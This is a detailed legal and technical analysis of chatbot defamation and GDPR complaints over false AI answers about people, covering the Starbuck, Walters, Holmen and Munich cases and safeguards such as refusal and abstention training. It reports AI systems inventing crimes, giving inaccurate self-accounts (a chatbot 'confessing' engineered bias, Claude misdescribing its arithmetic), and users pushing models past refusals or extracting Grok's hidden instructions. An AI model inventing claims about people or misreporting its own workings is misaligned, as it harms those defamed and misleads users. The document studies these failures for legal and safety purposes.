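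Google's main point about publication was that Starbuck had not identified who received the 22 statements, or in what circumstances. Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues were among the recipients, and that two unnamed people had asked him about things they had read, one about assault allegations and one about the Capitol. He also cited output from Google's AI indicating that false statements about him had gone to 2,843,917 different users. Google objected that he could hardly accuse the AI of habitually producing falsehoods and then rely on its output. Adams replied that to reject the figure she would have to assume the AI's output was never true, and that she could not draw such an inference in Google's favour. It was at least possible that the system recorded which users had received which statements.

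She acknowledged that Starbuck might be the only recipient of some of the statements, which would not count as publication in the legal sense. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that his side would eventually need the names of the two people. So the ruling does not establish that anyone besides Starbuck read any particular one of the 22 statements.

Google argued that a court cannot presume harm under the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives. Adams found that Starbuck's fear of attacks on his family was enough under either state's law, because emotional distress counts as harm.

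### When a chatbot testifies against its maker

Both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure for the purposes of the motion, so he has to show actual malice. As part of his argument, he alleges that Google's AI admitted to a deliberate, engineered bias meant to damage people Google's executives disagree with politically. Adams called the theory sensational but would not reject it before discovery, when each side has to hand over documents and answer questions. She thought it possible that the AI could review its own design, had found that somebody built it to defame him, and had reported this accurately. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, singles out this theory as the notable feature of the case.

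This is defensible as procedure, since a judge who may not weigh evidence can't weigh the confession either. But the confession is almost useless as evidence on its own. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a wrong account even of how it had added two numbers, and a model has less access to a company's motives than to its own arithmetic.

An expert witness could test the confession with control names, by asking the same model Starbuck's questions about a left-wing commentator, a gardening columnist and an activist who doesn't exist. If the model generates confessions of a plot against each of them about as often as against Starbuck, the confession is a default answer, like the dentists' back trouble. The wording of the questions also matters, because a question such as "Why did Google build you to smear me?" already contains the answer. Google suggests that manipulative prompts produced the admission.

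Even a confession that appeared only for Starbuck could have an innocent explanation. He has complained publicly since 2023 that Google's AI lies about him. A model trained on later web pages may have learned the claim that Google is biased against him from his own posts or from news reports about them, in which case the confession would only repeat his accusation.

Such an account could be reliable only if the chatbot is repeating hidden instructions from its maker. Chatbots receive these at the start of a conversation and can repeat them. In February 2025 users got Grok to reproduce an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI confirmed that an employee had added it. Even then, Grok's account was only a lead to the proof, which was the instruction itself. If Google had given its models an instruction about Starbuck, he could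 ask for it in discovery.

The figure of 2,843,917 users needs the same caution. A model can produce a number that precise without any data behind it, and chatbots don't normally have access to the company's usage records. Google's logs might show how many people asked about Starbuck and what answers they received. Until someone checks, the figure is an unverified claim from a system that, according to Starbuck's own lawsuit, invents claims about him.

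He would also have to tie the malice to specific people, because American law requires a claimant to show that the individuals responsible for the publication had that state of mind. A chatbot's reference to "Google executives" does not name any individual.

In China, a chatbot gave a user incorrect details about a university and promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. He sued the developer. In a judgment that became public in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court held that an AI system can't make a binding promise on its own or on the company's behalf. The claim concerned bad information rather than reputation, but the principle would also fit the confession in Starbuck's case, because what a model writes about its maker's commitments or motives isn't a statement by the maker.

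### Does it matter how hard the user pushed?

OpenAI argued from early in the Walters case that Riehl had kept pushing ChatGPT past repeated warnings. *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025) notes that Cason cited expert evidence that Riehl's prompting techniques, and his choice to ignore the warnings, had contributed to the false output. Cason treated his persistence as evidence of what he had read before he got the accusation, and so of what a reasonable person in his position could believe, rather than as a separate defence.

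That reasoning applies poorly to an answer that follows a refusal. "I cannot open this link" gives a reader good reason to distrust a summary of the linked page, but "I can't share private medical information about individuals" gives no reason to distrust a diagnosis. If anything, the refusal suggests that the model has the information, and a neighbour who keeps pressing until it answers "hepatitis B" may believe the answer more because it was hard to get. Developers could argue that anyone who has to manipulate a chatbot knows that its output is unreliable. No court has yet had to choose between these views, and the outcome may depend on what the model wrote before it gave the answer. A truthful "I have no information about her" would help the developer much more than a refusal.

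The prompts are likely to matter later in Starbuck's case. Particle News' *Google Moves to Dismiss Robby Starbuck Defamation Suit Over AI Outputs* reports Google's complaint that he had not disclosed them, and his lawyer's reply that the company was blaming the victim. Adams declined to infer manipulation without evidence. But "Who is Robby Starbuck?" and "List the crimes of Robby Starbuck" are different questions, and a jury would want to know which one produced the shooting allegation. American law also treats consent to a publication as a defence, which makes it harder for a claimant to sue over a false statement he provoked on purpose. Starbuck's case would be stronger if it relied on answers that strangers received to ordinary questions.

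In some disputes, nobody had pushed the model. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results, wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over its sales practices. The company alleges that customers cancelled contracts after reading this. If it can prove that, then unlike Walters, it has readers who believed the claim and a financial loss that resulted.

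A company has weak grounds to blame users for typing a hostile query that it suggested. In a case before the Munich Regional Court, the false summary appeared when users searched for one of two local publishers and added the word "scam". Google's autocomplete had suggested the word, according to UTS (2026), an Australian university.

The prompts that an evaluator keeps for scoring may therefore matter in court too. A false conviction that appears on the 66th attempt shows that the model can write it, but not that any member of the public has read it. The developer's lawyers would first ask for the other 65 attempts. A conviction invented in response to a prompt containing only the person's name would be stronger evidence for a claimant and a more urgent problem for the developer.

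Anyone who passes the answer on also risks liability. AEI points out that if a newspaper printed a defamatory claim from ChatGPT, the person defamed would have better odds against the newspaper than against OpenAI, because a journalist who relies on a chatbot without checking is careless. The same could apply to the neighbour who posts the hepatitis claim in the town's Facebook group. People who read it there don't see any warning or the exchange that produced the claim.

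### How much a warning protects the company

The line below Riehl's text box read, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Cason gave weight to such general warnings, but she also relied on two specific ones, that ChatGPT could not open the link and that its knowledge ended before the lawsuit began. According to the ABA Journal, OpenAI's expert testified that the output also contained contradictions and other red flags. It is therefore unclear whether the general warning alone would have been enough to defeat the claim. According to Eric Goldman's blog, suits of this kind would be pointless if it were, since every large chatbot carries such a warning.

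One good reason not to go that far is that a general warning appears under every answer, true or false, so it doesn't help the reader decide which to disbelieve. Companies also don't sell chatbots as fiction. In an earlier brief quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Walters' lawyers compared OpenAI to a gossip who begins each wild accusation with "Now this may not be true, but…". People repeat what such gossips tell them despite the disclaimer. Tedone expects warnings to carry less weight as users come to trust the systems and stop checking. Models have also become more accurate, which makes the remaining errors easier to believe.

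Google has been making OpenAI's argument in its own cases. In January 2026 it told a federal judge in Illinois that, given the disclaimers, ordinary users would not think AI Overviews conveyed facts, according to Law360's *Google* (2026). The argument may or may not hold for a chatbot, but it is an odd one to make about a summary that Google places above its search results to answer the user's question. Another suit, *Keene v. Google*, was still at the pleading stage in October 2026, when the claimant filed an amended complaint after a September ruling.

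In Delaware, Google argued that its warnings stopped any reasonable person from relying on the output and ruled out malice. Adams left both points open because Starbuck's complaint didn't mention any disclaimer, so she could not tell what the warnings said, how prominent they were or whether the people who read about him had seen them. A warning about unintentional errors also doesn't obviously rebut an allegation that the errors were deliberate. Adams noted that Delaware law doesn't require a recipient to have believed the statement, only that a recipient would understand it as defamatory. Riehl's disbelief might therefore have helped OpenAI less there.

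The Munich court was less receptive, holding Google directly responsible for the false summaries about the two publishers and issuing a temporary injunction. Security Management, a trade magazine, reports that the court denied the summaries free speech protection because an algorithm produces them, and that Google planned to appeal. PulseAugur's *Judge Rules Google Liable for Inaccurate AI Overviews*, describing what appears to be the same ruling, adds that the judge rejected the defence that users could check the sources, citing research that few people click through to them. This reasoning starts from what most users do, which is a better guide to how much damage a false summary causes than Cason's example of one experienced journalist who did check.

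The publishers also asked for a different remedy, an order to stop the false statements. A German court can grant one without finding that anyone was careless, so the fault requirement that defeated Walters does not apply. In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court had already ordered xAI to stop Grok from spreading the claim that the campaign group Campact was funded by taxpayers. American judges rarely order anyone to stop speaking before a full trial, and claimants there mostly sue for damages. If Varnholt wants the chatbot to stop telling patients about hepatitis, a court in Munich looks more useful than one in Georgia.

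### After the company has been told

Walters never told OpenAI about the error before he sued, but Starbuck alleges that he told Google in public posts, emails and two letters to its lawyers. This is probably the most important difference between the cases, because a company that knew only that its models err can learn from a complaint that a particular claim is false. American courts have also held that refusing to retract a false statement can support an inference of actual malice.

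How far the notices help Starbuck depends on details the court did not have. Neither side had attached the letters. Adams considered it possible that the letters listed the same statements as the complaint, that they reached the people responsible for the AI's output, and that those people could have acted and did nothing. All three would need proof. The letters also left more time to prevent some outputs than others. Five of the 22 outputs date from 14 August 2025, two days after the second letter, which is not much time to change a model. The claim about the shooting came on 17 October, eleven weeks after the first letter.

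A newspaper that receives a complaint knows which sentence to withdraw, but a model can replace one false claim with another. If it stops placing Starbuck at the Capitol, it may start saying he was convicted of assault, and a letter about the first claim doesn't cover the second. Under Cason's reading of actual malice, which focuses on the specific output, each new invention might need its own notice. A court could instead hold that a company is reckless if it knows its model keeps inventing crimes for one man and still lets it answer questions about him. The second approach makes more sense for a system whose falsehoods vary from one answer to the next, but it would push developers towards blocking names altogether.

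The first well-known complaint came from Brian Hood, the mayor of a shire near Melbourne. In 2023 he found that ChatGPT described him as having gone to prison for his part in a bribery scandal, when he had been the whistleblower. His lawyers wrote to OpenAI threatening to sue, but he dropped the matter in 2024 without filing a case, after a newer version had stopped making the claim. ChatGPT later cut off any answer that contained his name.

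Particle News reports that Meta settled with Starbuck in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser, and that no American court had by then awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. Because of the settlement, no court ruled on what Meta should have done once it knew about the false claim.

A useful notice gives the exact words, the prompt, the date, the product and model version, and evidence that the claim is false. An evaluator who finds an invented conviction already has most of this, and sending it to the developer gives the company a chance to fix the error. If the person the claim is about is told, they also have a record of when the company knew. In Germany, the Munich ruling would make that record less important if upheld on appeal. Google generally has to act on ordinary search results only after somebody points out a clear violation, but a company directly responsible for its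 summaries is answerable for a false one even before anyone reports it.

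## When the claim is false: data protection complaints

ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his sons, and he may have been the only person to read it. An American lawyer explains in Smith's *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him* (2025) that a defamation claim is hard to win if the statement reached nobody else. Holmen, who lives in Norway, complained under data protection law instead. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the European Union, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, lets people object to a false statement without showing that anyone else read it, believed it or acted on it. Complaining is free and a public authority investigates, but the process is slow. Holmen filed in March 2025, and the case was still pending in November 2026.

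### Accuracy, access, correction and erasure

The duties fall on the *controller*, which is whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Four of these duties matter most for false answers.

| Article | What the company must do | What Ilse Varnholt could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(d), accuracy | Keep personal data accurate, and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay | An end to answers that give her hepatitis B |
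| 15, access | Provide a copy of the data, with any available information on their source, and disclose who received them | The origin of the claim, if it has one |
| 16, rectification | Correct inaccurate data on request | A correction of the diagnosis |
| 17, erasure | Delete data in certain cases, for example if the company processed them unlawfully | Deletion of the claim |

Varnholt would hardly want the chatbot to replace the false diagnosis with her real one, so erasure would suit her better than correction.

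The accuracy duty is open to argument because it measures accuracy against the purpose for which a company uses the data. OpenAI told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that it had made clear since ChatGPT's launch that people should not treat the chatbot as an accurate source. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) summarises a May 2024 report on the question by a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which national authorities coordinate. The taskforce said that OpenAI processes the data to train a model, not necessarily to provide accurate information, but that users are likely to take the output as accurate anyway. OpenAI therefore has to explain how unreliable the output is, but doing so does not release it from the accuracy duty. These views were only preliminary, as the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement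 in Europe* (2026) points out. Warnings about unreliable output also helped OpenAI win its defamation case in Georgia.

### Why an invention can be personal data

The hepatitis claim probably counts as personal data about Varnholt under the GDPR, even though the model made it up. The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and the definition doesn't mention truth. If only true statements counted, nobody could use the right to have inaccurate data corrected. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that the special restrictions on data about health, religion and other sensitive matters apply whether or not the information is correct. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) recognises that people may extract personal data from a model that is inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically.

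A false output does not always support a complaint. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 analysis by Jansen and Per Meyerdierks, makes this depend on whether the output appears factual or fictional. If a user requests a crime story with a dentist called Varnholt as the poisoner, readers will take the result as fiction. If the user asks who Ilse Varnholt is and gets the same plot as a biography, they may take it as fact. The distinction is sensible, but it again raises the question of what a reasonable reader would believe, which the Georgia court answered in OpenAI's favour.

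The output also has to identify somebody. "Maria Schmidt is a convicted fraudster" may not identify anyone in particular, but it probably would if the output added that she is a vet in Lindenau with twin daughters. True details in a false answer therefore matter legally because they establish whom the answer is about.

An evaluator has the same duties. A spreadsheet of false answers about named volunteers contains personal data, some of it about health, and the volunteers can generally ask to see it and have it corrected. Answers about invented control names are not normally personal data, unless the details happen to fit a real person.

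### The birthday OpenAI would not correct

The privacy group noyb, which the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems co-founded, filed its first complaint about ChatGPT inventing facts with the Austrian data protection authority on 29 April 2024. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the chatbot repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure instead of replying that it didn't have the date. IAPP's *Alleged AI chatbot hallucination becomes basis of GDPR complaint* (2024) cites a Politico report that the public figure was Schrems.

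The man asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI refused, arguing that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to certain prompts, such as those containing his name, but only by blocking everything else about him too. He had also asked for a copy of his data, but according to datenschutz notizen's *A closer look at noyb's complaint against OpenAI*, OpenAI sent him only information about his account. The complaint by noyb says that OpenAI disclosed nothing about the sources or recipients of the data. The group wanted the Austrian authority to investigate, order OpenAI to answer the access request and comply with the regulation, and impose a fine.

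A birthday is a good test case because it is unambiguous and easy to prove, but it is still unclear what a correction would involve. If ChatGPT gave a different date each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did for Adam Kalai, the model probably held no wrong date for OpenAI to correct. If it always gave the same date, it may have learned that date from somewhere. noyb reports only that the answers were repeatedly wrong.

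The access request seems to be the stronger part of the complaint. OpenAI may not be able to find a birthday among a model's billions of parameters, but it could search its training data for an unusual full name. One of noyb's lawyers argues that a company can clearly keep records of its training data and so have at least some idea of its sources.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third and was serving a 21-year sentence. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime, but the answer was right that he comes from Trondheim and has three sons. Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children* adds that the answer's age gap between two of the boys was close to the real one.

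On 20 March 2025 noyb complained to Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model to stop it producing inaccurate results, and suggests a fine. OpenAI told the BBC that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained online search, which improves accuracy (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). noyb accepts that ChatGPT has stopped calling Holmen a murderer, but argues that the false data may still be in the system.

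It is unclear where the true details came from. Suppose that one Norwegian in 25 lives in Trondheim, one father in six has three children, and one such family in eight has only boys. A model guessing at random would get all three details right about once in 1,200 attempts. The real odds are probably better, since a story about murdered brothers needs several boys, but a lucky guess still seems unlikely.

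A simpler explanation is that Holmen supplied some of the details himself. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that he had previously asked about his brother and discussed other things in the same chat. noyb has published a screenshot of the accusation but not the whole conversation. The group says ChatGPT's memory function was off, but the chatbot could still use anything he had typed in the current conversation.

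noyb also says that the false answer could be reproduced in other users' accounts, which would rule out Holmen's conversation as the only cause. It has not shared evidence of this. The Decoder put the question to ChatGPT and four other chatbots and could not reproduce the accusation. This is only weak evidence against noyb, because ChatGPT had changed by then and the other four were different products.

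The murder story has no known source. noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing that connected Holmen's name with a murder. News reports about the complaint now mention his name alongside the alleged crime, so a model trained on them could garble them and generate the false accusation again.

### Does a model contain personal data?

noyb's argument about data left in the system depends on whether a model's weights can contain personal data at all. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority published a discussion paper that said they do not. Training breaks text into tokens and turns them into numerical relationships, and in Hamburg's view these no longer amount to stored information about a person. A company could then keep a language model without processing personal data. People could still use their rights over what users type into a chatbot and what it writes back, but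 not over the model itself.

The weak point in this argument is memorization. A compressed file also looks nothing like the text it contains, but compressing a patient's record doesn't make it anonymous. If a model can reproduce a 50-token passage from an email word for word, it must contain that information in some form.

National authorities had no common position, so in September 2024 Ireland's asked the EDPB for one. The EDPB's answer, Opinion 28/2024, came that December. It rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Information from the training data may be "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so authorities have to look at each model. A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant:

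- that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
- that a user could obtain such data by asking questions, intentionally or not

The assessment has to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. An answer that a model gives after its refusal fails can count against the developer if ordinary or determined users are likely to get that far. Companies can submit evidence of how well a model resists attacks, including results from the tests described in earlier sections. A model that reproduces a quarter of the most common Enron addresses would have trouble passing. A result like Luo's, where models completed unseen addresses as often as those from the training data, would help a developer.

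Even that may not be enough for a general chatbot, because the EDPB also wants evidence that no output relates to the people whose data went into training. On that wording, a model that answers questions about thousands of named politicians and athletes seems unlikely to count as anonymous, however few private details it leaks. National authorities must take the utmost account of the opinion when they investigate, but they still decide about each model themselves.

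Later developments have mostly moved away from Hamburg's view. In guidance published in July 2025, the French authority, the CNIL, follows the EDPB and expects developers to test whether personal data can be extracted from a model. In November 2025 a Munich court held in a copyright case that a model's parameters contained the song lyrics it had memorized. The legal question is different in copyright, but the technical argument is the same. The GDPR may also change. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), a leaked proposal from the Irish Presidency of the EU Council would put AI companies' interests ahead of people's fundamental rights. This is an opponent's description, and such a change would probably affect the right to train on personal data more than the duty to be accurate.

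### What there is to correct

For many false answers, the dispute about weights makes less difference than it seems.

| Where the false statement comes from | If the weights can contain personal data | If only the output counts |
|---|---|---|
| A false post that the model memorized | Correct or remove what the model stored | Stop the claim from appearing |
| Nowhere, because the model guessed | There may be no stored claim to remove, so stop it from appearing | Stop the claim from appearing |
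| Accurate pages that the model mixed up | What it stored may be correct, so stop the wrong combination | Stop the wrong combination |
| A false page found by live search | The weights are not the source, so stop repeating the page | Stop repeating the page |

The two views clearly differ only in the first row, where noyb has a good argument that hiding a false statement isn't enough, because the GDPR covers data a company holds internally as well as data it shares. But noyb's own archive search suggests that Holmen's case belongs in the second row. If no document called him a murderer, the model might still invent the same kind of story after OpenAI retrained it without any false documents about him. noyb could answer that a lasting tendency to accuse one particular man is itself information about him, but no authority has ruled on that.

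The third row describes the case of Martin Bernklau, a German journalist. In August 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called him a child abuser, a con man who preyed on widows and an escapee from a psychiatric institution, and gave out his address and phone number. Magnussen and Böhme, in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, explain that he had reported on these crimes from court. His articles were presumably accurate, but Copilot attributed the crimes to him.

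Microsoft blocked Copilot from using his name instead of correcting the answers. Magnussen and Böhme object that this could stop readers and employers from finding a journalist's work. Varnholt could also lose patients this way. The Garante had set a higher standard in April 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to offer people a way to have inaccurate data corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it was still researching correction, and meanwhile offered an email address and a form. A year later, it refused to correct or erase the birthday.

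### Italy's fine and the Court of Rome

The Garante has come closer than any other authority to ruling on false answers. On 30 March 2023 it temporarily restricted ChatGPT in Italy, partly because the answers did not always match reality. It suspended the restriction in April on conditions that included the correction tool. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) puts the fine at 1.58 percent of the company's 2023 worldwide turnover.

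The fine was for failings over the legal basis for training, information to the public, age checks, the reporting of a data breach and a publicity campaign that the Garante had ordered. It did not cover false answers. (Chiara's introduction lists accuracy among the breaches, but the decision's list does not.) The Garante treated inaccuracy as a continuing breach that it could no longer decide. Under the GDPR's *one-stop-shop* rule, a company with a base in an EU country deals mainly with that country's authority. Ireland's Data Protection Commission had recognised OpenAI's Irish base on 15 February 2024, so the Garante sent it the accuracy file.

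On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) holds that the Garante should have transferred the entire case once the Irish base existed, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision. The judge did not examine OpenAI's other objections, so the ruling doesn't clear OpenAI of the breaches. It also doesn't address whether ChatGPT's answers were accurate enough. The day after the ruling, the Garante could not yet say whether it would appeal. It has temporarily removed the decision from its website.

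Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, warn that the ruling may leave no authority able to punish OpenAI for what it did before it established a European base in February 2024. They doubt that the Irish authority has power over conduct that had ended by then. This problem is less likely to affect complaints about false answers, because OpenAI's models kept producing them after that date, and Holmen complained more than a year later.

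Those cases now depend largely on Ireland's data protection authority. noyb lists it as the lead in the Holmen case, and the latest update in noyb's log dates from June 2025. Poland's authority opened an investigation in 2023 after a security researcher complained about invented details of his life. As of March 2026, only Italy's authority had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

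Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has intervened in other AI matters without issuing fines. In 2024 it got Meta to pause its plans to train on Europeans' public posts, and went to court over X's use of such posts to train Grok, after which X agreed to stop. Both cases concerned the data used to train models. The observations chapter of *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC's report on its supervision of AI, has headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for accuracy. On 4 December 2026 the *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) announced talks with technology companies about AI agents and the training of related models.

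### Evidence when the answers vary

One false answer should be enough to show that a company's system produced a false statement about someone, but it doesn't show how often this happens, whether the model stored the claim, or whether a later fix worked. The evidence a complainant needs therefore depends on what they want the authority to order.

Anyone who finds a false claim about themselves needs the same records as for a useful notice to the developer, including proof that the claim is false, such as a certificate showing no criminal record. They should also keep everything they typed before the answer. Without it, the company can suggest that they supplied the details or asked for a story, as the doubts about Holmen's screenshot show. They should also keep copies of any correction request and the company's reply.

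Next, the complainant should repeat the question in new conversations and record every result, including the harmless ones. If the false claim appears in one answer out of 50, ten independent attempts will miss it 82 percent of the time, so a journalist who tries a few times and finds nothing has done little to refute the complaint. With 150 attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 95 percent. If the claim doesn't appear in 150 new conversations after a fix, the complainant can be about 95 percent confident that its rate is now below 2 percent.

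To argue that the weights contain the false claim, the complainant needs further evidence that the same unusual detail keeps appearing in new accounts with search off, but not in answers about control names. If the model generates a claim that Varnholt has hepatitis in one answer and tuberculosis in the next, that is good evidence that it is inventing illnesses for her rather than repeating a stored claim. She could still ask for an order to stop it from doing so.

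The company has better evidence than any complainant. It may have logs of the answers and copies of old model versions, and the GDPR requires it to show that it complies. An authority can demand information, as the Garante did twice from OpenAI, and could ask the company to run the question several hundred times on the version that produced the false answer. The company can't run this test if it has deleted that version, so a complainant should ask the authority early to have the version preserved.

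OpenAI told the Garante that it trains its models to refuse to give private or sensitive information about people. If a model gave a false answer only after being pushed past a refusal, OpenAI could argue that this training was the reasonable step the accuracy duty requires. The argument is plausible if the false diagnosis appeared only after an elaborate attack, but much weaker if a neighbour got it by asking twice. Complainants should therefore keep the refusals as well as the false answer, to show how much effort it took to get past them.

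## Choosing safeguards against leaks and against false claims

While its refusal holds, a model trained to refuse questions about private people won't tell a neighbour that Ilse Varnholt has hepatitis B or a slipped disc. Once the refusal fails, the model may give the true diagnosis, give the false one or say it doesn't know, depending on what it has stored and what else the developer has done. Most other safeguards don't work equally well against leaks and false claims, and some reduce leaks but increase false claims.

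### Training to refuse

The developer first has to decide which questions the model should refuse. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) requires the model to decline when a user asks for private or sensitive details about somebody, even if they are available online. The model may give a mayor's office number but not her personal one, and it should cite a source for personal data where possible. In one example of a bad reply, the model plans to guess employees' email addresses from their names, so the rule covers correct guesses as well as leaks.

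OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, and reorganised it in October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the reorganised version similar overall to the previous one, but with more emphasis on "exposing private personal information" as a reason for rules that no user can override. However, KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

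Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude must weigh against others, such as access to information. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules of action. Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI, in its December 2024 version, instead sets rules for users. It forbids them to track people without their consent, or to use personal data without consent where the law requires it.

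These differences affect scoring. Under OpenAI's rule, an evaluator can usually tell from the question and the answer that the model should have declined. Two evaluators applying Anthropic's text could reasonably disagree, because the right answer depends on who is asking and why. Google's policy covers the user's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether a given Gemini answer was acceptable. An evaluator comparing the three companies' models should write one rule for all of them instead of scoring each model against its maker's text.

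### What a failed refusal uncovers

Suppose two models each refuse 950 of 1,000 questions about private people's illnesses. One has been trained only to refuse, and the other has also been trained to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information. The remaining 50 questions get past each model's refusal training, and each model has stored information about two of the 50 people. The first model answers all 50 questions, producing two leaks and 48 guesses, most of them false. The second produces the same two leaks but, if its additional training still works, answers "I don't know" to the other 48. A report that gives only the refusal rate would score both models at 95 percent.

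Reliable refusals can also keep a developer from noticing that a model invents facts about people. If the model nearly always declines to discuss people's illnesses, testers see hardly any wrong diagnoses to correct. They may test for invention with questions about public figures instead, and learn little about what the model would say about a private person, such as a dentist, if it stopped refusing.

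Abstention training helps here only if it still works after refusal fails. It may not, because the two behaviours overlap inside the model. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on pairs of questions that differed only in whether there was a reason to decline. For example, "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" might be paired with the same question about a novel that doesn't exist. They averaged the differences within such pairs to get a direction for missing knowledge. They also calculated separate directions for harmful requests and ambiguous questions.

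Subtracting the harmful-request direction made the model refuse less, as expected, but it also changed how often the model abstained on questions about things that don't exist. For example, when asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, the unaltered model answered that it didn't recall any such character. The altered model named Emily Lacey, an actress it had made up.

The directions for missing knowledge and harmful requests overlap modestly. They scored 0.19 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, while two random directions in a model of this size would typically score about 0.02. This agrees with Son and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of reply overlap internally but remain distinguishable.

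Itai and colleagues had a judge model count abstentions, not false answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model invents facts after a failed refusal. Their evidence of invention is a single example. They used only two small models and altered the models' internal activity, which a chatbot's users can't do. They also didn't train a model to abstain and then check whether it still abstained after a refusal failed.

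A developer could directly test whether training a model to admit ignorance about little-known people still works once the model is pushed past refusal. The developer would give one copy of the model this extra training, leave another copy without it, and ask both the same questions about volunteers and control names, such as those of invented dentists. Only the answers that got past a refusal would count. If the trained copy still replied "I don't know" about the invented dentists, the training would have worked.

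Changing the missing-knowledge direction also affected the model's refusals, so a developer who makes a model less hesitant about ordinary facts should retest its privacy refusals.

### A price for wrong answers

Training to abstain needs a scoring rule that makes guessing unattractive. Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence threshold *t* in the question. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has confidence *p* in its answer, its expected score is

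*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

Suppose a user asks whether Varnholt has a criminal record, and the model is 70 percent confident that she was convicted of tax fraud.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 0.5 | 1 point | 0.7 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 | Answer |
| *t* = 0.9 | 9 points | 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2.0 | Abstain |

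If the model's confidence is accurate and it faces the same choice about 1,000 people, it falsely accuses 300 of them at the lower threshold and accuses nobody at the higher one.

Even 0.9 is lax for a claim like this. At that threshold, a model that is 91 percent confident will answer, and 90 of every 1,000 such accusations will be false. The threshold should depend on how harmful a false answer would be. If a false answer is *c* times as bad as a right answer is useful, the formula gives *t* = *c*/(1 + *c*). For somebody who puts *c* at 999 for a false claim that a person was convicted, *t* is 0.999. A model could hardly ever be that sure about a private person from memory, so in practice it would need a source.

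The threshold doesn't protect against leaks. The better a model has stored a fact, the more likely that fact is to pass, so Varnholt's slipped disc could get through at *t* = 0.9 while the hepatitis claim doesn't. The rule would award a point for revealing the slipped disc. If the scoring also subtracted points for true private facts, answers would lose points whether they were true or false, and the model would go back to refusing. A developer therefore needs refusals to hold back the true answers and a threshold to screen the guesses that come out when refusals fail.

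### Confidence about little-known people

A threshold works only if the confidence behind it is calibrated, and calibration over all questions isn't enough. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers with 90 percent confidence. Of these, 9,500 are about well-known people, and 94 percent of them are right. The other 500 are about people like Varnholt, and 14 percent of them are right. In total, 9,000 answers are right, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. But 86 percent of its answers about little-known people are false, and a threshold just below 0.9 would block none of them.

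This kind of error is likely because a model may be as confident about a stereotype, such as dentists having back trouble, as about a stored fact. A half-recognised name may have a similar effect.

Control names are an easy check. If no dentist is called Antje Brockfeldt, any confident diagnosis of her is miscalibrated. Measuring accuracy on real people requires volunteers, and more of them as the threshold rises. If 29 independent answers are all right, an evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the model is right more than 90 percent of the time. Reaching the same confidence for 99 percent requires 299 independent answers with no errors.

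Abstention training also transfers poorly from one subject or model to another, and later fine-tuning can erode it, according to earlier findings cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026). A hospital that adapts a chatbot to its own documents should therefore test again whether it abstains when it should. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length had become worse at abstaining. Instructing them to abstain where appropriate helped, without making them much less precise about when to abstain, but according to the paper such instructions probably don't solve the underlying problem.

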